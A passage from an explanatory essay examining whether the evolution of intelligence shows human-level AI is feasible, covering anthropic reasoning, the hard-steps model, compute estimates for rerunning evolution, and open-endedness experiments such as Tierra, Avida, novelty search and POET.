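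What they call the argument from problem difficulty continues as follows. If the problem is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers, in which case engineers will probably solve it before too long. This version leaves open how engineers will solve it.

The more specific argument from evolutionary algorithms replaces those steps with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat natural selection's search on a human timescale. Engineers could then produce human-level intelligence by running an evolutionary search.

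The weak point in the problem-difficulty version is the step from evolution to engineers. People do find some things easy that evolution rarely or never managed. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives the examples of fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. Evolution has large populations and a great deal of time, while people have theories and can plan ahead. But it doesn't follow that people will be better at every problem, and we can't learn from the history of life how good AI researchers are at finding new ideas. Shulman and Bostrom point out a dilemma. The argument needs some optimism about researchers, which has to be justified by other evidence. But with enough optimism, evolution becomes irrelevant, because we could expect researchers to solve even problems that natural selection couldn't.

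The evolutionary-algorithms version depends less on human cleverness and much more on computing power. Both versions fail if human intelligence was a fluke.

### Every observer finds that intelligence evolved

It is natural to think that if a trait evolved on the one planet we have examined closely, it can't be all that improbable. This reasoning is sensible for sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find prey. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it, and we would still be here to notice its absence.

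Intelligence is different, because a planet where it failed to evolve has nobody to notice. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possible worlds. In "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life follow it. In "Hard Intelligence", such brains evolve on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both worlds, every civilisation that studies its past will find that evolution produced it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that occurs because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

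Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, we can infer from our existence about which world we are in. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, you know the set-up, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

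One approach starts from the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA): reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers in your "reference class", such as all the people God created. Before you see your room number, you have learned nothing about the coin, since on either result everyone in the class finds themselves in a room. Heads stays at one half. The number changes this. On heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but on tails only 10 people in 1,000 are. Heads therefore makes your observation 100 times as likely, and its probability is

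(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

Other philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), on which the fact that you exist favours hypotheses with more observers. Shulman's slides make this more intuitive with the example of a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one random number from the directory on heads and a hundred on tails. If the show phones you, the coin probably landed tails, because tails made a call to you a hundred times as likely. Similarly, someone who accepts SIA in God's Coin Toss starts by thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, and the two factors cancel.

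| | Chance of heads before seeing the room number | Chance of heads after finding it is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Discovering that intelligence evolved on our planet is like waking up in one of the rooms. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member makes this discovery whether intelligence was hard or non-hard to evolve, so the discovery can't support the premise that it was non-hard. Under SIA, the discovery supports the premise overwhelmingly, because Non-hard Intelligence would produce about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations. Even if all the biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, SIA would still favour Non-hard Intelligence almost as strongly.

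SIA counts only observers who see what we see, which is that intelligence arose late on Earth and that the sky appears empty. If intelligence evolved very quickly everywhere, few civilisations would appear on planets as old as ours, and an earlier one might have colonised Earth before we could evolve. SIA may therefore favour intelligence that typically takes a few billion years to evolve over intelligence that appears almost at once. Either way, Hard Intelligence has a negligible probability under SIA.

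That is suspiciously strong for a conclusion that requires almost no biology. Shulman and Bostrom note that SIA has similar consequences elsewhere. For example, if you give any positive probability to the world's containing infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain that it does. Defenders of SIA accept such results, and for them the premise is safe. But SSA has a weakness too, because its answer depends on the reference class, and nobody has found an agreed rule for choosing one. In God's Coin Toss, the probability of heads goes back to one half if your class includes only people who already know they are in the first ten rooms. Still, anyone who thinks facts about animals and fossils should matter here has reason to work with SSA and ask which facts an observer could have failed to find.

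### Octopuses, crows and elephants

An observer's own ancestors must have become intelligent, but other branches of life need not have, so the selection effect doesn't cancel the evidence from any that did. Shulman and Bostrom use sonar as a simple example. Suppose you think sonar is equally likely to exist on 1 per cent of planets with observers like us or on all of them. Finding it on Earth then makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first, by the same arithmetic as the room number.

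Several lineages have independently become fairly intelligent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus found a lobster in a corked fishbowl, went back and forth between the bowl and its den in apparent frustration, and finally gripped the bowl and the cork and pulled. Our lineage split from that of crows about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to the great apes in some respects.

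The similarities may extend to brain circuits. The economist Brad DeLong quotes a report describing mature circuits in birds and mammals that look remarkably alike, although they develop in a different order and in different parts of the brain. Octopus brains look nothing like either. So there seems to be more than one way to build an animal that solves problems.

This evidence counts against one important way the premise could be false. Getting from a worm's nervous system to the abilities of a crow or an octopus probably did not require extraordinary luck, since it happened several times on one planet. It is less clear how far this conclusion extends.

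The lineages may all have benefited from the same lucky accident in a common ancestor. Their worm-like ancestor already had nerve cells, which Shulman and Bostrom treat as having evolved only once. A shared inheritance can be easy to miss. Animals evolved eyes many times, but all those eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which the common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of that ancestor's nerve cells could have been just as useful for intelligence, and that feature could have been a one-in-a-trillion accident. Crows and elephants may also have benefited from a later accident, if the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs made room for brainier animals in general.

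Animal intelligence might also be of a kind that can't be extended to ours, just as chess programs beat every human at chess but nobody can extend one into a scientist. The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes one way this could have happened. In its scenario, a brain has an easy part that natural selection can steadily improve and a hard part that it almost never finds. For a long time the easy part works with a crude substitute for the hard one. Then, by extraordinary luck, the hard part appears in one lineage and works with the connections that are already there. Almost everything about that brain would have evolved in the ordinary way, and its relatives would look impressively close to it, but the hard part would still be very difficult to produce. The post offers no evidence that human brains are like this, but it shows that human intelligence could have required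 a very lucky step even though apes and crows are clever.

Finally, the fact that no other species on Earth has reached human-level intelligence is only weak evidence that the last stretch was hard, because the first species to build a technology may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction and now occupy the role that a second technological species would need. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* suggests that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our close relatives, and that our own species may then have "pulled up the ladder". Whether modern humans wiped out the Neanderthals remains controversial.

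### Counting the lucky steps

The timing of human evolution offers a separate clue. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared the Earth's age with how long it will remain habitable. Shulman and Bostrom restate his comparison with newer figures, writing that evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation and that the Sun will evaporate the oceans in somewhat more than another billion.

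Carter then considered how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, if a planet stayed habitable for ever. Nobody can calculate this from biology. If it took far less time than the life of a star, most civilisations would appear early, and we should be surprised to find ourselves so late. If it took about as long as the life of a star, the match would be an odd coincidence, since the evolution of brains has no obvious connection with how fast stars burn. If it took far longer, most planets would become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved, but on the few where it did evolve, it would tend to appear fairly late, as it did on Earth. Carter therefore preferred the last option and concluded that intelligence is rare.

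He traced the rarity to a small number of "hard steps". His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines a hard step as an essential step that is unlikely to happen in the time available. The economist Robin Hanson explained the mathematics with the example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where we hear only about successes. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In one successful attempt, they take about 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks can be identified by their short times, but the three hard ones take similar times, although the hardest would normally take a hundred times as long as the easiest of the three.

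Suppose a step takes an average time τ, which is much longer than the available time *T*. The chance that it happens by some earlier time *t* is about *t*/τ, and the chance that it happens by *T* is about *T*/τ. So if we know that it happened by *T*, the chance that it had happened by *t* is (*t*/τ) ÷ (*T*/τ) = *t*/*T*, which does not depend on the difficulty τ. With *n* hard steps in a fixed order, the corresponding chance of finishing them all by *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

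This limits how many hard steps there can have been. Humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, of successful planets would finish that early. With 20 steps the figure is about 1 per cent, and with 100 it is about 2 in 10 billion. We can therefore rule out hundreds of hard steps spread over the course of evolution. But we can't use the model to work out how unlikely each step was, because a step with odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ fits the dates as well as one with odds of 1 in 100.

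The model also limits where hard steps can be. If the arrival of humans was the last of seven, the other six should be scattered evenly over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since our line split from the chimpanzees' is then under 1 per cent. For the whole history of the primates, up to 85 million years, the chance is about 11 per cent. So at most one hard step probably separates us from an ape-like brain, but one could be enough to stop an evolutionary search.

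Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge a further gap. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on almost every planet, but most have a design that can never become very intelligent, and whichever design comes first shuts out the rest. High intelligence would then be rare, but we could not tell this from the timing on the planets where it evolved, because their history would be the same as if every design worked.

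#### A challenge to the model

In 2025 the geobiologist Daniel Mills and three colleagues argued in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may be no hard steps. They took the five most popular candidates from eight published lists: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals with many cells, and *Homo sapiens*. These are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, as the model predicts, and each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking them improbable.

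But a step can look unique without being improbable, because the evidence for other cases may have disappeared. The amoeba *Paulinella* independently turned captured bacteria into permanent structures for photosynthesis about 100 million years ago, something biologists had long believed only one other lineage had ever done. The descendants of that other lineage include more than half a million species of land plants, while only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If those three had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would not know that the step had happened twice. A successful innovation can also prevent repeats by using up the opportunity. The origin of life may be an example, since photosynthesis later filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun.

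Mills and his colleagues suggest that humans appeared late because conditions on Earth were unsuitable earlier. If complex animals need an atmosphere that takes billions of years to form, they will appear late even if they evolve without great difficulty. Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could think of nothing that would have delayed it. The slow formation of a suitable atmosphere could have delayed it, which weakens his argument. Mills and his colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and their alternative does not show that evolution was certain to produce something like us.

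In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Andrew Watson (2025) defended the model but accepted much of the point about delays. In the original version, the last of *n* steps should come on average at a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period, so the arrival of humans 80 per cent of the way through suggests four steps. Watson added waiting periods during which the next step can't occur, such as the roughly half a billion years between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and an oxygen-rich atmosphere. With 1.5 billion years of waiting, the best fit falls to between two and three steps. Watson counts the emergence of humans as one, which leaves one or two in the distant past. He favours photosynthesis and cells with a nucleus as the candidates.

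Astronomers may be able to test this. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, almost no planets around other stars should have air like ours. If there are no hard steps, such planets should be common wherever life has had enough time. Some planets can build up oxygen without life, so Watson wants to see traces of methane alongside it.

Only some of these steps matter for machines. An engineer who already has computers doesn't need to invent photosynthesis or the cell nucleus, and even if those were flukes, they imply little about how hard it is to design a mind. The candidate that matters is *Homo sapiens*, which appears on all eight lists. Watson keeps it because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. Mills and his colleagues had questioned whether it belongs there, because other animals also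 use tools, solve problems and learn from each other, and anthropologists struggle to name a single trait that accounts for human technology. The fossil record therefore partly supports the premise that the evolution of minds was not hard. The premise is best supported for the stretch from simple nervous systems to clever animals, and most uncertain for the short stretch from clever animals to humans.

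### The price of running evolution again

Even if the premise is true and evolution needed no special luck, the evolutionary-algorithms version of the argument still requires enough computing power to repeat the search. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much by counting neurons, reasoning that testing how well each candidate thinks takes the most computation in evolving a mind.

There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. This estimate is generous because most insects are smaller than fruit flies. Multiplying it by ten to include all other animals gives 10²⁵ neurons. The humans who lived before farming contributed fewer than 10¹⁸ of these. Shulman and Bostrom then imagined simulating 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year, so the computer would have to run a billion times faster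 than life.

The amount of computation needed also depends on how much detail the simulation includes. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOPS is the number of these operations per second. The table multiplies out their figures, and the last column gives the total number of operations in the year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds).

| Kind of simulation | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS needed to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
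|---|---|---|---|
| Models of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neurons with many separate compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

The range is thus about 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. Shulman and Bostrom give 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, but their lower figure seems to be an error. With 10²⁵ neurons and a billionfold speed-up, it would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, far less than any figure they list.

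The correction strengthens their claim that even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that rate would bring a 10¹⁵-fold increase, to 10³¹ FLOPS, which would just meet the printed lower bound but fall a thousand times short of the corrected one.

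In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She estimated that evolution took about 10⁴¹ FLOP in total, based on roughly 10²⁵ FLOPS in all the nervous systems alive at any one time and 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution. This is close to the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10⁴¹, because 10²⁵ neurons at one operation per second give the same rate. Despite this agreement, the total remains uncertain, because simulating neurons more realistically would raise it by up to ten orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how much of their detail matters for thinking.

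By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger. If later training runs have used a hundred times as much compute as Grok 4, her figure is still two trillion times larger than theirs.

A sensible engineer would not copy evolution so literally, because much of natural selection had little to do with intelligence. Much of it acted on things like the contest between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, and in dangerous places selection did little to favour animals that learn slowly and live long. An engineer could select directly for reasoning and could probably judge a candidate without simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom thought that such shortcuts might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or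 25 orders of magnitude, and they found no good way to narrow this down.

The estimate is too low in one respect, because it leaves out bodies and surroundings, which the physical world provided for evolution. Simulating them in complete physical detail would be infeasible, and testing real robots instead would take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom thought that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably do better than a copy of nature. Even so, they doubted that the computation could be reduced enough to make the evolutionary-algorithms version of the argument work, and they considered the problem-difficulty version stronger.

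### Why cheaper machines do not refute the estimate

The evolution estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP is an upper bound. It was meant to show how much computation would be enough if every other method failed and engineers had to repeat evolution's whole search. Language models can now write working programs and solve difficult mathematical problems after training that used a tiny fraction of that amount, which is consistent with an upper bound. It would count against the estimate if someone spent 10⁴¹ FLOP on a fair imitation of evolution and got nothing intelligent.

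The bound also depends on the premise about luck. If only one life-bearing planet in a million produces human-level intelligence, an engineer should expect to need about a million reruns, which raises the bound from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷. Under Hard Intelligence there is no useful bound. Language models built with far less compute don't show how much luck evolution needed, because nobody made them by rerunning evolution.

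The developers' main advantage over evolution was human text. They train these models on trillions of words by people who had evolved brains and thousands of years of accumulated culture. The text records arguments, recipes, proofs and corrected mistakes, so a model that learns to predict it picks up a good deal of what its writers worked out. The developers also chose the network's design and trained it by gradient descent, so they didn't have to rely on random mutation.

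The training figure therefore leaves out most of the computation involved. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each lived for 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds) and had 10¹¹ neurons running at 1,000 FLOPS each, their brains performed very roughly 10³⁴ FLOP in total, about 20 million times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Most of that went on seeing, walking and gossiping, and very little contributed to anything written down. But that small part was still a great deal of computation, and a model's developers get the resulting text with almost no effort.

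So language models are better evidence than birds or octopuses that machines can do intellectual work, and they make the existence argument less necessary for showing this. They are poor evidence about what variation and selection can achieve from scratch. An evolutionary search that uses a language model to propose changes doesn't test that either, since it starts from what people have already written.

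## Can evolution in a computer keep producing new things?

Repeating evolution at full scale is not feasible, but researchers have been running small versions of it on computers for more than thirty years. In most of these runs, new forms appear quickly at first, and some of them surprise the researchers, but after a while only minor variations appear. Life on Earth has been evolving for nearly four billion years without obviously settling down like this. Researchers call the ability to keep producing new things open-endedness, and the computer runs seem to lack it.

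### A definition that people can test

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term by means of an observer. A system produces a series of artefacts, which could be organisms, game strategies or research papers. The observer studies them in order and tries to predict the ones to come. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the error the observer should expect in predicting artefact *T* after seeing only the first *t*. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

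1. Novelty: for every *t* and every later artefact *T*, there is a still later artefact *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*). However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict lies further ahead.
2. Learnability: for every artefact *T* and any *t* < *t*′ < *T*, ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*). Seeing more of the series makes any given later artefact easier to predict.

A random-number generator that prints digits from 0 to 9 fails the novelty condition. The observer first learns that each digit appears a tenth of the time. After that, every digit carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of surprise, so later digits are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues give the similar example of a television showing static. Their second example is a television that keeps switching to unrelated channels. It keeps surprising the observer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the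 next one, so it fails the learnability condition.

With a chess program, the answer depends on whether the program is still learning. A finished program follows a fixed rule, and an observer who could model that rule would eventually have nothing left to discover. A program that improves by playing against itself changes its rule as it learns. Hughes and colleagues discuss AlphaGo, which learned Go this way, and treat its successive versions as the artefacts. Later versions made winning moves that experts would have thought unlikely. Experts who studied those moves played better but still lost to the next version, so AlphaGo was open-ended for strong players. An average player reaches a point where the moves no longer make sense, and an imaginary oracle who already knows perfect play would never see anything new. Chess has a finite number of positions, so even the best series of chess programs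 must eventually stop producing anything new.

The biosphere is harder to judge because the answer depends on what the observer cares about. A naturalist who had watched life since the first cells, and had so far seen only bacteria, would find a jellyfish hard to predict and a city harder still, so novelty seems to hold. Learnability holds too, because evolution reuses what it has. Someone who had seen the front legs of early land animals would be less surprised by a bat's wing, which has much the same bones. But if the naturalist cared only about chemistry, the novelty may have largely ended for her billions of years ago, because microbes had most of life's basic ways of getting energy long before there were animals.

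The observer decides which mistakes count in ℓ, so the definition depends on her interests. A student reading a laboratory's papers, for example, doesn't try to predict the font. We therefore can't say whether a system is open-ended until someone specifies an observer and a measure of error. No finite run can show that novelty will continue for ever, so Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be finitely open-ended, up to some time horizon.

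### Tierra: parasites, then a standstill

In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a computer world of programs that copy themselves. Ray wrote the first program by hand, in 80 instructions. It found its beginning and end, reserved free memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time and set the copy running. The memory had room for 60,000 instructions, or about 750 such programs. When the memory filled up, the system removed old and faulty programs to make space. The system also flipped bits at random, so some copies differed from their parents.

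Ray designed only the first program in Tierra. Tierra had no fitness function, so its programs evolved by natural selection. Shorter programs soon spread because they took less time to copy. Then parasites appeared, with only 45 instructions and no copying code. They ran a neighbour's copying code instead, which Tierra's rules allowed. Parasites need hosts, so the two kinds rose and fell in number together. Some hosts evolved resistance, and others evolved a way to divert a parasite's processor time to copying themselves. Ray also found programs that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats that exploited the groups.

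The burst of invention did not last, and longer runs mostly produced further variations on copying and on exploiting other programs' copying, which were almost the only things worth doing in Tierra. Selection often favoured simplicity, and one self-copying program had just 22 instructions. In the later 1990s Ray spread Tierra over a network of computers. He hoped that a larger and more varied world would set off something like the rapid appearance of new animal forms in the Cambrian period, but it didn't.

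### Avida: a hard function and its stepping stones

Avida is a later world of self-copying programs, in which researchers can reward particular abilities. Lenski, who ran the long experiment with bacteria, published a study using Avida in 2003 with Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami. Programs that performed logical functions on strings of binary digits received extra processor time, which let them produce more offspring. The hardest function, EQU, outputs 1 wherever two strings agree and 0 elsewhere, so from 1100 and 1010 it gives 1001. The only logical instruction the programs had was NAND, which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 elsewhere. EQU takes at least five NANDs in the right arrangement, plus instructions for moving the numbers around.

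The researchers also rewarded eight simpler functions, which take one to four NANDs, and doubled the bonus with each additional NAND. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. They then ran 50 populations in which only EQU earned a bonus, and it evolved in none of them. If rewarding the simpler functions made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about four times in a billion.

The populations took more than one route to EQU. It could still evolve when the researchers stopped rewarding some of the simpler functions. In the lineage they examined most closely, one mutation badly harmed the program in which it occurred, but the next program in the line could not have performed EQU without that mutation.

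So selection can build a complicated function if the simpler ones leading to it are useful in themselves. Researchers call these simpler functions stepping stones. Hinton and Nowlan's twenty-connection problem had none, and evolution without learning failed there for the same reason it failed in the 50 control populations. But Lenski and his colleagues supplied the stepping stones themselves, by choosing functions that could serve as parts of one another and rewarding each one. Their result doesn't show how often stepping stones exist in problems that nobody has arranged to include them. The set of rewarded functions was also finite, so once a program performed all nine, it could only become more efficient at them.

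### Dropping the objective

Usually nobody knows which intermediate designs lead to a solution, and a sensible-looking score can steer the search away from them. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) calls this deception. Suppose a simulated robot in a maze is scored by how close it finishes to the exit. If only a wall separates a dead end from the exit, robots that enter the dead end score well, and the search breeds from them. The correct path may first lead away from the exit, so robots that take only the first part of it score badly and leave no offspring.

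Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit:

1. Run every robot and record where it finishes.
2. Score each robot by the average distance from its finishing point to the nearest finishing points of other robots, past and present.
3. Breed from the robots with the highest scores, and store some of the most unusual ones in an archive, so that later robots earn nothing for repeating them.
4. Go back to step 1. The experimenters check whether any robot has reached the exit, but this does not affect its score.

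Hitting the first wall counts as new only the first time, and once robots have finished in all the easy places, reaching a new one takes some skill. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs. The same algorithm found it in 3 of 40 runs with the distance score and in 4 of 40 with parents chosen at random, so in that maze the distance score was no better than random selection. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), a longer account of the work, reports that novelty search also did better at teaching a two-legged robot to walk.

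The maze's walls helped novelty search by limiting the places where a robot could finish. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search rarely found the exit. Most new behaviors are useless, and in a large space novelty search can spend all its time on them.

Perhaps the clearest case of deception comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images from about 2008 to 2016. Small neural networks drew the images, visitors chose which ones to mutate, and anyone could continue from someone else's published picture. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces one lineage from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car. It also cites an earlier finding that evolutionary search fails to reproduce the site's images when given them as targets. The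 same algorithm and encoding had already produced those images, so neither can explain the failure. Visitors succeeded because they weren't trying to get a car when they picked the frog. Gradient descent reproduces the images well if it starts with a suitable network, so the target mainly misleads blind mutation.

#### Keeping the best of every kind

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, looks for variety without giving up on quality. Suppose an engineer wants fast walking robots. She chooses two features, such as height and weight, and divides each into 50 ranges, which gives a grid of 2,500 cells. The search then goes as follows:

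1. Test some random designs and put each in the cell for its height and weight. If two belong in the same cell, keep the faster one.
2. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its design and mutate the copy.
3. Measure the new design's height, weight and speed.
4. Put it in its cell if the cell is empty or holds a slower design. Then return to step 2.

A tall, heavy robot competes only with other tall, heavy robots, so the search keeps designs that a single ranking would throw away. Some of these may be mediocre overall but the best of their kind, and may later lead to an excellent design. In one test, Mouret and Clune used the method to design small neural networks that recognise patterns. The best networks it produced beat those from an ordinary evolutionary search, even though the search was spread over the whole grid.

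*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect in a program that evolved images for many categories at once. A good image in one category often descended from the best image in another, apparently unrelated one.

### POET: evolving the problems too

A grid of 2,500 cells can hold at most 2,500 designs, and once a robot can get through a maze, it has little left to learn there. POET, the algorithm in the 2019 paper, therefore evolves the problems along with the solutions. The problems are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground, and the solutions are neural networks that control a two-legged walker. A walker gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

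POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, and repeats three operations:

1. It mutates courses whose walkers are already doing well. It keeps a new course only if a copy of the old course's walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial, and it favours courses unlike earlier ones. When there are too many, the oldest drop out.
2. It trains each walker on its own course. At every step it tests 512 slightly altered versions of the network and moves the network's parameters towards the versions that did better.
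3. It tries the walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker if a visitor does better.

Wang and colleagues used POET's training method to train new walkers directly on each of three hard courses that POET had created and solved. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9 on the course with wide gaps, 39.6 on the rough ground and 13.6 on the high stumps. These walkers had learned to stand still in front of an obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling.

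A fairer comparison method started on flat ground and moved to slightly harder courses, each closer to the target, using as much computation as POET. It solved many of the easier targets but fell well short on the harder ones. When Wang and colleagues stopped POET from swapping walkers between courses, it solved none of the courses in the most difficult class.

In one of these swaps, a walker benefited from training on a different course. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept tripping, but eventually learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after more training, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training.

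The comparisons favour POET in one way, because all the targets were courses that it had already solved. It might fail on a course that an engineer picked in advance, and Wang and colleagues accept that it can't guarantee reaching a particular target. They did show that a standard training method can fail on a problem when training starts there but succeed when it goes through other problems first.

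### Why the new things stop coming

Researchers usually attribute the standstills to a fixed score, a poor encoding, a world with too little in it, or a lack of computing power. The experiments with mazes, Picbreeder and EQU show that a fixed score can block a search. But removing the score is not enough, because Tierra had none and stalled anyway, and novelty search got lost when the maze had no outer wall.

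A search's encoding, the way it represents its candidates, limits what it can ever produce. POET described each course by a handful of numbers, such as the height of the stumps and the width of the gaps. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these numbers with a small neural network that generates the ground and can grow more complicated as it evolves. In the original POET, the number of courses that were new, suitably difficult and eventually solved levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In the new version, it was still rising at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000.

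Besides the new encoding, Enhanced POET had a different measure of novelty and a stricter rule for moving walkers between courses. Wang and colleagues tried each of those two changes with the old encoding and got courses about as varied and difficult as before, so the new encoding is the likely cause of the longer run.

A better encoding can't make up for a world with too little variety. Wang and colleagues expect even the enhanced version to level off, because a two-legged walker can cross only a limited range of terrain. Hughes and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. The world offered 25 billion variants of its tasks, yet new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. In nature, organisms make up much of one another's environment. Trees evolved leaves, which made it possible to live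 as a caterpillar or a giraffe. Tierra had a little of this while its parasites and hosts were evolving, which was also when it produced the most new things.

Lack of scale is the hardest explanation to test. The Avida experiment had 3,600 programs at a time, while each of Lenski's flasks holds hundreds of millions of bacteria. Those bacteria went more than 30,000 generations before any began using the citrate around them, so a system that seems to have stalled may sometimes just need more time. The original POET, though, gained little from running longer once it had levelled off. AdA did better with a larger network and with a wider range of tasks, which suggests that extra computing power helps most when there is more to discover. Nobody has run a very rich artificial world at anything near the scale of a flask of bacteria.

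More recent systems also leave much of their variety unused. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) found that many variants in archives of agents that edit their own code were short-lived and contributed nothing to later progress. The word "open-ended" is also used more loosely now. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a system that edits itself but scores every version on a fixed set of test problems.

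### Language models as judges of what is interesting

If most novelty is worthless, something has to pick out the part worth pursuing. On Picbreeder people did this, but people get tired. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting, and many recent systems use them as judges. Some use a model to choose which task an agent should learn next, or which research idea is the most promising. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes ASAL, a method that uses a model trained on pictures and captions to search for simulations of artificial life. In one mode, ASAL looks for simulations whose frames match a written description. This can find striking patterns, but it means the search has a fixed target again.

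Earle and colleagues tested models as judges more directly by rebuilding Picbreeder with Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of the visitors. The model saw 15 images at a time and chose which to breed from. After 20 generations, it published one titled image for later sessions to build on. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated each set-up six times. They measured how well the published images covered a list of 1,824 everyday things, how varied the images looked, and how varied their subjects were. Higher is better in every column.

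| Who chose the images | Everyday things | Visual variety | Variety of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the original site | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| The model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model, with a quarter of its selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| The model, with 1,000 different personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The model steered towards recognisable objects almost as well as people did, but its archives were hardly more varied than random ones. It kept selecting a few favourites, and many archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same image. Adding randomness to its selections made the images look more varied but did not eliminate this "stubborn favoritism". A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse and showed stronger favouritism.

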